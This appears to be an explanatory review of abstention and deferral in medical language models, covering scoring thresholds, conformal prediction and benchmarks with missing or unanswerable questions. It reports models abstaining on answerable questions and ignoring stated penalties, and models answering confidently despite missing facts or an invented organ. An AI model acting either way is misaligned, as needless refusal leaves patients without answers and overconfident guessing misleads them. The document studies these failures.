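Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

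p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is higher than the score for abstaining when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses k points and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer when its odds of being right are better than k to 1. The threshold probability is 0.50 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3, 0.90 for k = 9 and 0.99 for k = 99. A model that is 85% sure should answer if an error loses 3 points and abstain if an error loses 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

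The harm from a wrong answer varies widely between clinical questions. Bad advice on whether to take an antihistamine in the morning or the evening may leave a patient drowsy for a day. A wrong dose of morphine for a child may be fatal, so k should be far higher and the threshold much closer to 1. The harm can also differ between patients who ask the same question. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) point out that a wrong decision can do more harm to a patient who has other illnesses. People have to turn such differences into numbers, or the model has to infer them from the case description, which the researchers did not test.

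The formula assumes that every wrong answer to a question does the same harm. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 92% chance of a strained muscle, a 6% chance of a heart attack and a 2% chance of something minor. With k = 9, it should answer "strained muscle". But if missing a heart attack loses 50 points and missing the minor condition loses 1, the average score for that answer is 0.92 − 0.06 × 50 − 0.02 × 1 = −2.1, so the model should defer. For questions like this, the developer needs a probability for the top answer and for every serious alternative.

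Deferral also has a different value from abstention. If the question goes to a clinician who has a chance h of being right, and the referral costs c points in time and delay, deferring is the better choice when

p < h − c / (1 + k)

With k = 9, c = 0.5 and a clinician who would be right 85% of the time, the model should defer only when its chance of being right is below 80%. The simpler rule would withhold every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, including some more reliable than the clinician's. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) also applies a penalty to each abstention, in a system that passes questions from models to people.

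All of these rules need a calibrated probability. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 80% of the time, those answers pass a threshold of 0.90. With k = 9, they score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so abstaining would have been better. A developer can still use an uncalibrated score by finding the best cut-off on labelled questions, but must repeat the search for each value of k. A calibrated score needs no search because the formula gives the cut-off for any k.

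### What a cut-off does to 1,000 questions

In the MedQA test by Bentegeac and colleagues, 79% of GPT-4o's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones had token probabilities above the best cut-off. The model got 89% of the questions right, so 1,000 such questions would divide as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off (answered) | 703 | 14 | 717 | 98% |
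| Below the cut-off (referred) | 187 | 96 | 283 | 66% |
| All questions | 890 | 110 | 1,000 | 89% |

The rule refers 283 questions to clinicians, including 96 of the 110 that the model got wrong. The model had answered two-thirds of the referred questions correctly, so overall accuracy improves only if the clinicians get more than 66% of them right. If they get 80% right, the whole system is right on about 93% of all questions.

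Whether this is worthwhile depends on k. The next table shows the total score for 1,000 questions if a referral scores 0.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer everything | Use the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 689 |
| 3 | 560 | 661 |
| 9 | −100 | 577 |
| 99 | −10,000 | −683 |

Using the cut-off scores better than answering every question once the penalty for an error is about twice the credit for a correct answer. When the penalty is more than about 50 times the credit, even 98% accuracy is too low, and referring every question scores better.

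The "best" cut-off in this study also rests on an unstated assumption about how harmful errors are. Bentegeac and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the largest difference between the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. For GPT-4o, this is the same as maximising the score with k at about 8, because right answers were about eight times as common as wrong ones. For Phi-3-Mini, which was right 56.5% of the time, the equivalent k is only 1.3. The index therefore gives errors much less weight in the weaker model, although an error from either model would do a patient the same harm.

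The 98% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off on the same questions they used to measure its performance. Accuracy would fall much further on harder questions. If GPT-4o got only half of a clinic's questions right, and the same shares of right and wrong answers passed the cut-off as in the study, its accuracy on the answered questions would be 86%.

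### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the compromises available at every cut-off, rather than at just one. To draw it, a researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and moves the cut-off down the list, plotting at each step the error rate among the answered questions (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

With a useful confidence score, the error rate rises as coverage increases, because the less confident answers are more often wrong. With a useless score, the curve is roughly flat at the model's overall error rate. The table gives points on the curves for GPT-4o, calculated from Bentegeac and colleagues' figures. The last row shows the best possible results, from a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

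| Rule | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 11% |
| Stated confidence, best cut-off | 62% | 5% |
| Token probability, best cut-off | 72% | 2% |
| Perfect ranking | 89% | 0% |

Deferring based on stated confidence would send about 100 more of every 1,000 questions to clinicians than deferring based on token probability, and would still let through twice as many errors.

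Researchers sometimes reduce the curve to one number. Wang and colleagues use the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which averages accuracy over every possible share of withheld answers. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as on its confidence scores. A model that is right 89% of the time gets about 0.89 even if its confidence scores are uninformative, while a model that is right half the time gets only 0.85 even if its scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one. The area is therefore a fair way to compare two confidence scores from the same model, but a poor way to compare how well different models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

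A count of abstentions is much less informative than a risk–coverage curve. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) examined models that grade clinical answers and could abstain from grading. It lists the evidence that would establish whether abstention works as a safety mechanism: risk–coverage curves, calibrated thresholds, a concentration of errors among the withheld cases and a measured benefit from physician review.

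### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer decides how often the set should contain the right answer, and labelled questions determine how large the sets must be. A simple version for multiple-choice questions with a target of 90% works as follows:

1. The developer collects labelled questions like those the system will receive, for example 499 of them.
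2. Each question gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 450th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n questions and a permitted miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, every option gets a score of 1 minus its own probability. The set contains the options whose scores are no higher than the cut-off.

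Suppose the cut-off is 0.85 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four options of a new question. The options' scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. Only the first two are below the cut-off, so the set contains those two options.

The method relies on the new question being like the labelled ones. If all 500 questions come from the same source in random order, the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 500 positions in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 450 is 90%, and in that case the right answer is in the set. (Ties can only raise the figure.)

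This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a weaker model needs larger sets. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), for example, the sets averaged 2.9 options for Qwen3-14B and 4.4 for a much smaller Qwen3 model. A set that contains most of the options meets its target but doesn't help a clinician choose. A 90% target is easy for an accurate model to meet; GPT-4o's top answer alone was right on 89% of the MedQA questions.

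The system can use the sets to decide when to defer, answering when the set contains one option and referring the question otherwise. But the 90% coverage rate is for all sets, and it may not hold for the questions the system answers. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 sets contain a single option, and that 100 of the 1,000 miss the right answer. If 90 of those misses are among the 600, the system is wrong on 15% of the questions it answers.

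The guarantee is also an average over similar questions and does not hold for each patient or kind of patient. If 90% of the questions concern adults and 10% concern children, the sets could contain the right answer for 94% of the adult questions and only 54% of the children's, and the average would still be 90%. A doctor who treats only children would find the right answer missing from nearly half of the sets.

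Even the average coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) can fall when the mix of patients changes. If the share of questions about children rises to half, coverage in this example drops to 74%, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a correction that gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU's general questions, it achieved better coverage than the standard version when the subject changed.

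How much a shift reduces coverage varies. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target on synthetic data when the mix of groups changed. On a language task, the standard method stayed close to the target, but its results varied more than those of the proposed correction. Neither paper tested its method on patients' questions, so a hospital would have to check coverage on its own cases, preferably for each group of patients.

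### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The methods described so far apply the rule outside the model. A developer could instead put the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, which would be convenient if errors were more serious on some questions than on others.

Wu, Tam and colleagues tested this on 1,273 MedQA questions with six models from 2024. In the riskiest setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 8 and refusing scored 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 0.89. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another gave the scoring rule and allowed the model to refuse. Prompt chaining used three separate calls, in which the model answered, rated its confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer. The table shows the average score per question.

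| Model | No scoring rule | Scoring rule in the prompt | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.475 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.324 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.818 | −0.789 | −0.083 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.661 | −0.520 | −0.316 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1.370 | −1.325 | −0.537 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −1.062 | −1.026 | −0.835 |

Stating the rule hardly helped. Separate calls helped every model, but four of the six still scored below 0, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

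The models could often do the arithmetic when the task involved nothing else. In a gambling problem with no question to answer, they declined the gamble 93% to 99% of the time when taking it could only lose points. With graduate-level science questions under the same scoring, they refused to answer only 6% to 42% of the time. With the separate calls, the models explicitly calculated the expected score much more often. Without that calculation, a model could also be too cautious. One response included the argument that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain, even though its stated confidence was 0.95 and answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

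The option to refuse hurt scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. If a right answer scored 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a blind guess among four options gained points on average. The models still refused some questions, and the three-call method lowered the average MedQA score from 0.774 to 0.741. Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to refuse in such cases.

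#### Evidence from general questions

The other tests of stated penalties use questions from outside medicine. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models abstained at almost the same rate across the whole range. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

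The researchers then applied the formula themselves to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard academic questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining scores 0. Yet all ten models remained below 0 because their confidence was too high for the formula to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% and had an expected calibration error of 0.50.

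*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward for abstaining affected GPT-5 mini more than the penalty for errors did. The model was tested on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, 41.8% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 increased the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.70 to 0.994, but the error rate stayed about the same, at 42.5%.

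Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. This was an improvement, but it wasn't obedience to the scoring rule. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, a model that wants points should never answer. GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers that it would have got right. (The researchers identified these by asking for a best guess after each abstention.)

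Their full prompt also asks for a confidence score and lists principles such as truthfulness and humility. When asked a plain question, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the time and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. It answered only 25% when the prompt left out the request for confidence. A simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt for this model, with 32% of answers wrong at the same 56% coverage. The full prompt did better than the cut-off for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

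Moon's experiments distinguish between a model's willingness to abstain and its response to the threshold. They tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training, on short factual questions. The prompt set a threshold t and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeded t.

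At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Someone who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the 91% for careful compliance.

Larger models may respond better. Moon reports that in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues, which proposed this wording, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than a policy of always abstaining.

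In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) also found that the prompt's wording mattered more than the size of the penalty. They removed the right option from mathematics questions and allowed models to abstain. On questions that GPT-5-mini could otherwise solve, it chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time with a penalty of 0.5 and 13.2% with a penalty of 2. The rate fell from 23.5% with a prompt that stated only the penalty to 12.8% with one that also told the model to abstain if no option was valid.

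When a threshold is applied outside the model, raising it never lets more answers through. Moon asked each model whether its answer was right, recalibrated the probability of "yes", and applied a threshold to the result. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, whereas with the "I abstain" line in the prompt they answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The external threshold scored higher because the models answered many more questions. But when Moon recalibrated the probabilities on one set of questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA, the score was lower than if the models had always abstained.

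### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model that ignores a stated penalty could still use its own confidence to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four-option factual questions that were not specifically medical. They first measured confidence without allowing abstention, then asked the same questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence, measured as its temperature-scaled token probability, predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

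To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity separately for high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence.

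This is good evidence that something related to confidence controls abstention in Gemma, but the researchers may have changed more than the model's confidence in its answer. They selected the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so adding the difference between the two groups may have made the "abstain" option itself more or less likely.

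Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The prompt may have encouraged this because it described abstaining as seeking advice from an "oracle" model. The same prompt produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

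Even when a model's confidence influences whether it abstains, it may abstain on the wrong questions. When GPT-4o could abstain freely, it withheld 57% of its answers, but accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. On a separate set of similar questions, its temperature-scaled token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, withholding the 57% of answers with the lowest probabilities would have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%.

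## Whether models abstain on questions they cannot answer

Most of the abstention tests described so far used questions that a well-informed person could answer. Other tests include questions that a model should not answer, however much it knows. Researchers usually make these by altering examination questions, and what counts as a good response depends on how the question was altered.

A medical question can be unanswerable for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If a researcher deletes the unprotected sex and the white blood cells in the urine from the MedQA question about the man with painful urination, a doctor would want to know more before naming a cause. If the researcher instead removes *Chlamydia trachomatis* from the options, the doctor can still diagnose the man and should reply that the answer is not listed. A question about a disease of an invented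 organ has no correct answer to find. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested models on a related problem, questions from cancer patients that rest on a false assumption, and found that the models often failed to recognise or address the assumption.

### Deleting the decisive fact

*Knowing When to Abstain*, published in January 2026, introduced MedAbstain, a benchmark that removes a key fact from medical questions. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose absence would most obscure the answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on four versions of each question: with and without the deleted fact, and with and without an option to abstain.

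The table shows results on AMBOSS without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy columns come from the versions without an abstain option.

| Model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, fact deleted | Abstention, complete | Abstention, fact deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 43% | 0.4% | 2% |
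| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 36% | 37% | 45% |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained most often, but it also abstained on 37% of the complete questions. Deleting the decisive fact raised that rate by only nine points, so most of its abstentions were not a response to missing information.

GPT-4.1 never abstained, but that may not be a fault, because it still answered 60% of the questions correctly after the deletion. With that chance of being right, a model should answer unless the penalty for an error is at least 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. The benchmark sets no such penalty. Its prompt also discourages abstaining, with a statement that exactly one option is correct and a request for the model's "best effort" to select it.

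The researchers conclude that offering the abstain option affected the models far more than deleting information did. They base this mainly on the size of conformal prediction sets, which grow when a model is less certain. But some of the growth comes simply from having another option. A model that guesses blindly needs about nine-tenths of the options in its set to include the right one 90% of the time, so an extra option adds about 0.9 to the average size. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4.1-nano's average set on AMBOSS grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers added. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every model. In the stronger GPT-4.1, without such prompts, the abstain option increased the average set from 2.41 options to 2.72, while deleting information increased it to 3.28.

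Human annotators checked a sample of 50 questions, using answers from Qwen models. They judged abstention appropriate in 38 of the 49 labelled cases with a deleted fact (77.55%). The model abstained in seven cases, and the annotators agreed with five of those decisions:

precision = 5 / 7 = 71.43%

recall = 5 / 38 = 13.16%

The low recall means that the model answered 33 of the 38 questions on which a clinician would have deferred or asked for more information. Its precision was below the 77.55% that a model abstaining at random would average, since abstention was appropriate on that share of the questions. The model abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that a clinician could answer (18%) and on 5 of the 38 that a clinician could not (13%). These numbers are too small to show that its choices were worse than random, but there is no sign that they were better.

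Worked examples in the prompt affected some models more than the researchers' summary of the gains as "negligible" suggests. With four examples, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on AMBOSS fell from 8% to 6% for complete questions and rose from 11% to 29% for questions with a deleted fact. The model may simply have copied the examples rather than become better at judging when to abstain, because only the examples for questions with a deleted fact included some where "abstain" was the right answer.

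The researchers also report that enabling thinking mode in Qwen models slightly lowered abstention, which they note agrees with AbstentionBench, but their AMBOSS figures support this only weakly. On complete questions, Qwen3-14B abstained 23.7% of the time without worked examples and 2.6% of the time with them. The rate reported with thinking off is also 23.7%, and the rate with thinking on is 13.1%, the average of the first two figures. Most of the other Qwen models' accuracies follow the same pattern. The comparison therefore seems to show the effect of worked examples rather than of thinking.

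### Removing the right option

In their August 2026 study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and left the question text unchanged. The table shows how often each model chose this option, its average stated confidence, and how often it chose a wrong option with confidence above 80%. The table omits Llama 3 because its reported share of confident wrong answers is larger than its share of wrong answers.

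| Model | Abstained | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | nearly 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. Its average confidence fell by 12 points, from 81% on the original questions, when the right option was removed, compared with a fall of about 5 points for GPT-4o. Withholding GPT-5's answers when its confidence was below 80% would therefore stop most of these errors, but would probably also withhold many right answers to ordinary questions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe model confidence as largely insensitive to the lost information, which fits Mistral much better than GPT-5.

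The wording of the replacement option also makes the abstention rates hard to interpret. If a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and the other options are vitamins A, D and K, the correct answer, vitamin C, is not listed. "Insufficient information" is also false, because the question gives enough information to answer it. Since no option is true, a low abstention rate may partly reflect models avoiding a false statement.

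*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) avoided this problem by adding the option "None of the other answers is correct" instead. The system prompt also told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed. On 300 MedQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong option 16% of the time, GPT-5.5 14%, Grok 4.3 9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 8%. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the rates were between 25% and 41%. Even the MedMCQA rates are far below the 81% for GPT-5 in the August study, though the two studies differ in their models and prompts as well as in the option's wording.

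Afrasyab also removed the whole patient description and offered an option for insufficient information. The four models still answered 9% to 22% of the MedQA questions and 86% to 92% of the MedMCQA questions, but a model can answer many of MedMCQA's short factual questions without a patient description. Because the same deletion can make one question unanswerable and barely affect another, researchers need to check what each deletion removed.

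The August study also tested warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete or insufficient, without changing the questions. GPT-5's confidence fell only from 81% with no warning to 80% with the strongest. This was reasonable, because the questions were as complete as before and GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, though Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat it as a failure to recognise uncertainty. Overconfident models benefited more from the warnings. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o mini's share of confident errors fell from 25% to 16%.

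### An organ that does not exist

Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA in Nature Communications in 2025 to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, the test adds "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer" to the usual four options and requires a confidence rating with each answer. Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have a correct answer among the medical options, 115 have "None of the above" as the answer, and 162 are unanswerable. The unanswerable questions include 100 about the Glianorex, an organ the researchers invented.

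Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol and another system, Jev, without telling them that some questions had no answer. A separate reanalysis, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano with a prompt that also asked whether more information was needed. The table compares how often models chose each of the two special options when that option was the correct answer. The GPT-4o figures come from Griot and colleagues.

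| Model | Prompt | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | No warning | 74% | 9% |
| Jev | No warning | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | No warning | – | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Warned of unanswerable questions | – | 44–52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Asked if more information was needed | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Asked if more information was needed | 19% | 26% |

The models' overall ability does not explain well how often they recognised unanswerable questions (last column). GPT-4.1-nano answered only 56% of all the questions correctly, yet it recognised about three times as many unanswerable ones as GPT-6 Sol, which answered 83% correctly. GPT-4o's rate rose more than tenfold with a warning that added no medical knowledge. The extra question asked of GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano may have acted as a similar hint.

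GPT-5.5's confidence scores were fairly good on this test, with an expected calibration error of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.819, but its average confidence in wrong answers was high. Judging by its totals, it got about 91% of the answerable questions right, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.5 may have scored lower partly because it abstained on some answerable questions.

Reasoning did not reduce GPT-6 Sol's abstention in this test. Of the 162 unanswerable questions, it identified about 7 (4.3%) as unanswerable without reasoning and about 14 (8.6%) with medium reasoning.

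The scoring also affects these rates. Jev chose a medical answer for 52 of the 100 Glianorex questions, "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. The benchmark accepts only "I don't know", though "None of the above" is arguably true of an organ that doesn't exist. Counting both as declining to give a medical answer raises Jev's rate from 10% to 48%. Jev also used "I don't know" very selectively, since 17 of the 18 questions on which it chose that answer were unanswerable.

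### Self-knowledge or a different task

A model that picks a medical answer about the Glianorex may not have detected that the organ is invented, or it may have detected this and picked the option most likely to be marked correct. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), an earlier test in which each Glianorex question had a medical answer keyed as correct, shows that the second strategy can work. Physicians averaged 27%, about what guessing would give, while models averaged 64% and often relied on shallow cues and test-taking strategies.

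*Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that such choices don't show a lack of self-knowledge. When its author gave ChatGPT a question about the Glianorex and then asked "could you be wrong", ChatGPT recognised that the organ was fictional. To check that ChatGPT had not seen the benchmark in training, the author invented Clapzym Morphistic Disorder, which ChatGPT also recognised as fictional. So a model can have information about its own ignorance that it doesn't use in its first answer.

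That experiment is inconclusive because the follow-up is a strong hint. A model that withdraws every answer when challenged would also pass. A fair test would ask the same follow-up after questions about real organs and count how many correct answers the model withdraws.

Adding an abstain option also suggests to the model that some questions may have no good answer, and telling the model to use the option suggests this more strongly. A high abstention rate could therefore come from the model recognizing which questions it cannot answer or from a general tendency to abstain. Comparing abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions under the same prompt distinguishes the two, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on MedAbstain.

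The model's first reply may matter more to a patient than what it could recognise if challenged. GPT-4o improved from 4% to about half when given a warning. Developers can put that warning in the system prompt, but it doesn't protect patients who use the model without it.

### When a missing fact makes no difference

A model can also abstain too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Granite model trained to abstain chose "I Don't Know" when asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The monitor is a colour label that shows whether heat has spoiled a vaccine. The paper presents this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question, but the answer key contains an answer. Abstaining may be better than guessing, but it doesn't help a nurse who needs to know whether the vaccine is usable.

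In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested both errors with 16 clinical scoring systems. One is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

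A 78-year-old man has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure but has never had heart failure, a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. If he has no diabetes, he scores 2. The table shows what happens as facts are removed from his record.

| Missing from the record | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | High risk |
| Diabetes | 2 | 3 | High risk |
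| Diabetes and blood pressure | 1 | 3 | Unable to determine |

With only diabetes missing, a model that abstains is too cautious, because the man is at high risk whatever the blood test shows. With both facts missing, a model that answers is guessing. In general, if T is the threshold, the decision is settled when

lowest score ≥ T or highest score < T

and is unsettled when the lowest score is below T and the highest is at least T.

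Watanabe and colleagues first asked each of eight models to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on the ones it explained correctly, so wrong decisions were unlikely to come from not knowing the rules. A physician wrote and checked the 94 cases. About a third were complete, about a third were incomplete but had enough information to decide, and about a third did not have enough information to decide. The models could answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient did not meet it, or that they could not determine whether the patient met it.

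Every model was at least 93% accurate on complete cases. The next table shows accuracy on incomplete cases. The plain prompt asked only for a decision, while the cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain.

| Model | Settled, plain | Settled, cautious | Unsettled, plain | Unsettled, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
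| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

Premature decisions were much more common than needless abstention. GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of the unsettled cases with the plain prompt. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised this to 57%, and also encouraging the model to abstain did not raise it further.

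With the cautious prompt, six of the eight models tested by Watanabe and colleagues improved on unsettled cases without losing any accuracy on settled ones. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, also improved on unsettled cases but lost accuracy on settled ones. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that reducing premature decisions "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention. That conclusion is based on a correlation of −0.45 across 24 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation mostly reflects differences between models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious.

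The physician also classified 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step prompt. In 102, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing fact and based its answer on it. In the example above, a model might assume that the man's blood pressure was normal because the record didn't mention it, and place him at low risk. In another 18, the model abstained or chose the more severe category because a fact was missing, without checking whether that fact could change the result. Asking the models to judge their own answers, and keeping only the ones they approved, did not improve accuracy on unsettled cases.

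The benchmark tests this skill using explicit points and a threshold. Most clinical decisions have neither, so a clinician or model can't calculate whether a missing fact matters. Watanabe and colleagues tested no clinicians, reasoning that perfect performance is possible in principle. But clinicians also reach premature conclusions, so the results don't show whether the models do worse than the people they might assist.

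### Missing information in conversation

Free-text replies can rarely be scored this exactly. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models reply. The same four models then judged whether each reply acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked for clarification. Averaged across the four judges, Claude Opus 4.8 answered confidently despite the missing text in about 8% of its replies, Grok 4.3 in 23%, GPT-5.5 in 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 32%.

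The results varied considerably with the judge. GPT-5.5 labelled 14% of its own replies as containing a confident answer, while the other three judges labelled 30% of them that way. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the replies and considered 52% and 70% appropriate, while the four model judges rated 66% to 84% appropriate.

Some of the disagreement comes from the deletions. The 50 replies were to 33 shortened messages. Afrasyab judged that 14 of these messages were still answerable and that 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing uncertainty was not the right aim. The judging models accepted an average of 79% of the 28 replies to clinical messages that did lack relevant information, but the three human raters accepted only half by majority vote. Afrasyab was one of those raters, though the stricter independent clinician accepted only 46%.

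## Recognising missing information and asking for it

A clinician who lacks a fact can usually ask for it. If the record of the 78-year-old man with atrial fibrillation omits both diabetes and blood pressure, it isn't enough to work out his stroke risk. But asking whether he has high blood pressure may be enough to show that he is at high risk, because a yes raises his lowest possible score from 1 to 2, the threshold for that category. Abstaining would leave him without an answer, and referring him would take a clinician longer than it would take him to answer the question.

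The scoring rule for abstention also shows what a question is worth. Suppose a patient with stomach pain has a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of gastroenteritis, and an error loses 3 points. The model should answer only above 75%, so it should not answer yet. Suppose also that 80% of patients with gastroenteritis have watery diarrhoea, compared with 10% of those with appendicitis. If the patient reports diarrhoea, the chance of gastroenteritis rises to 84%. If not, the chance of appendicitis rises to 87%. The model can now answer either way, and it will be right 86% of the time:

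0.86 − 0.14 × 3 = 0.44

Asking is therefore better than abstaining if the time and trouble of the question amount to less than 0.44 points. A question about a symptom that is equally common in both illnesses would be worth nothing here. If an error lost 9 points, the threshold for answering would be 90%, and the model would have to ask something else or refer the patient.

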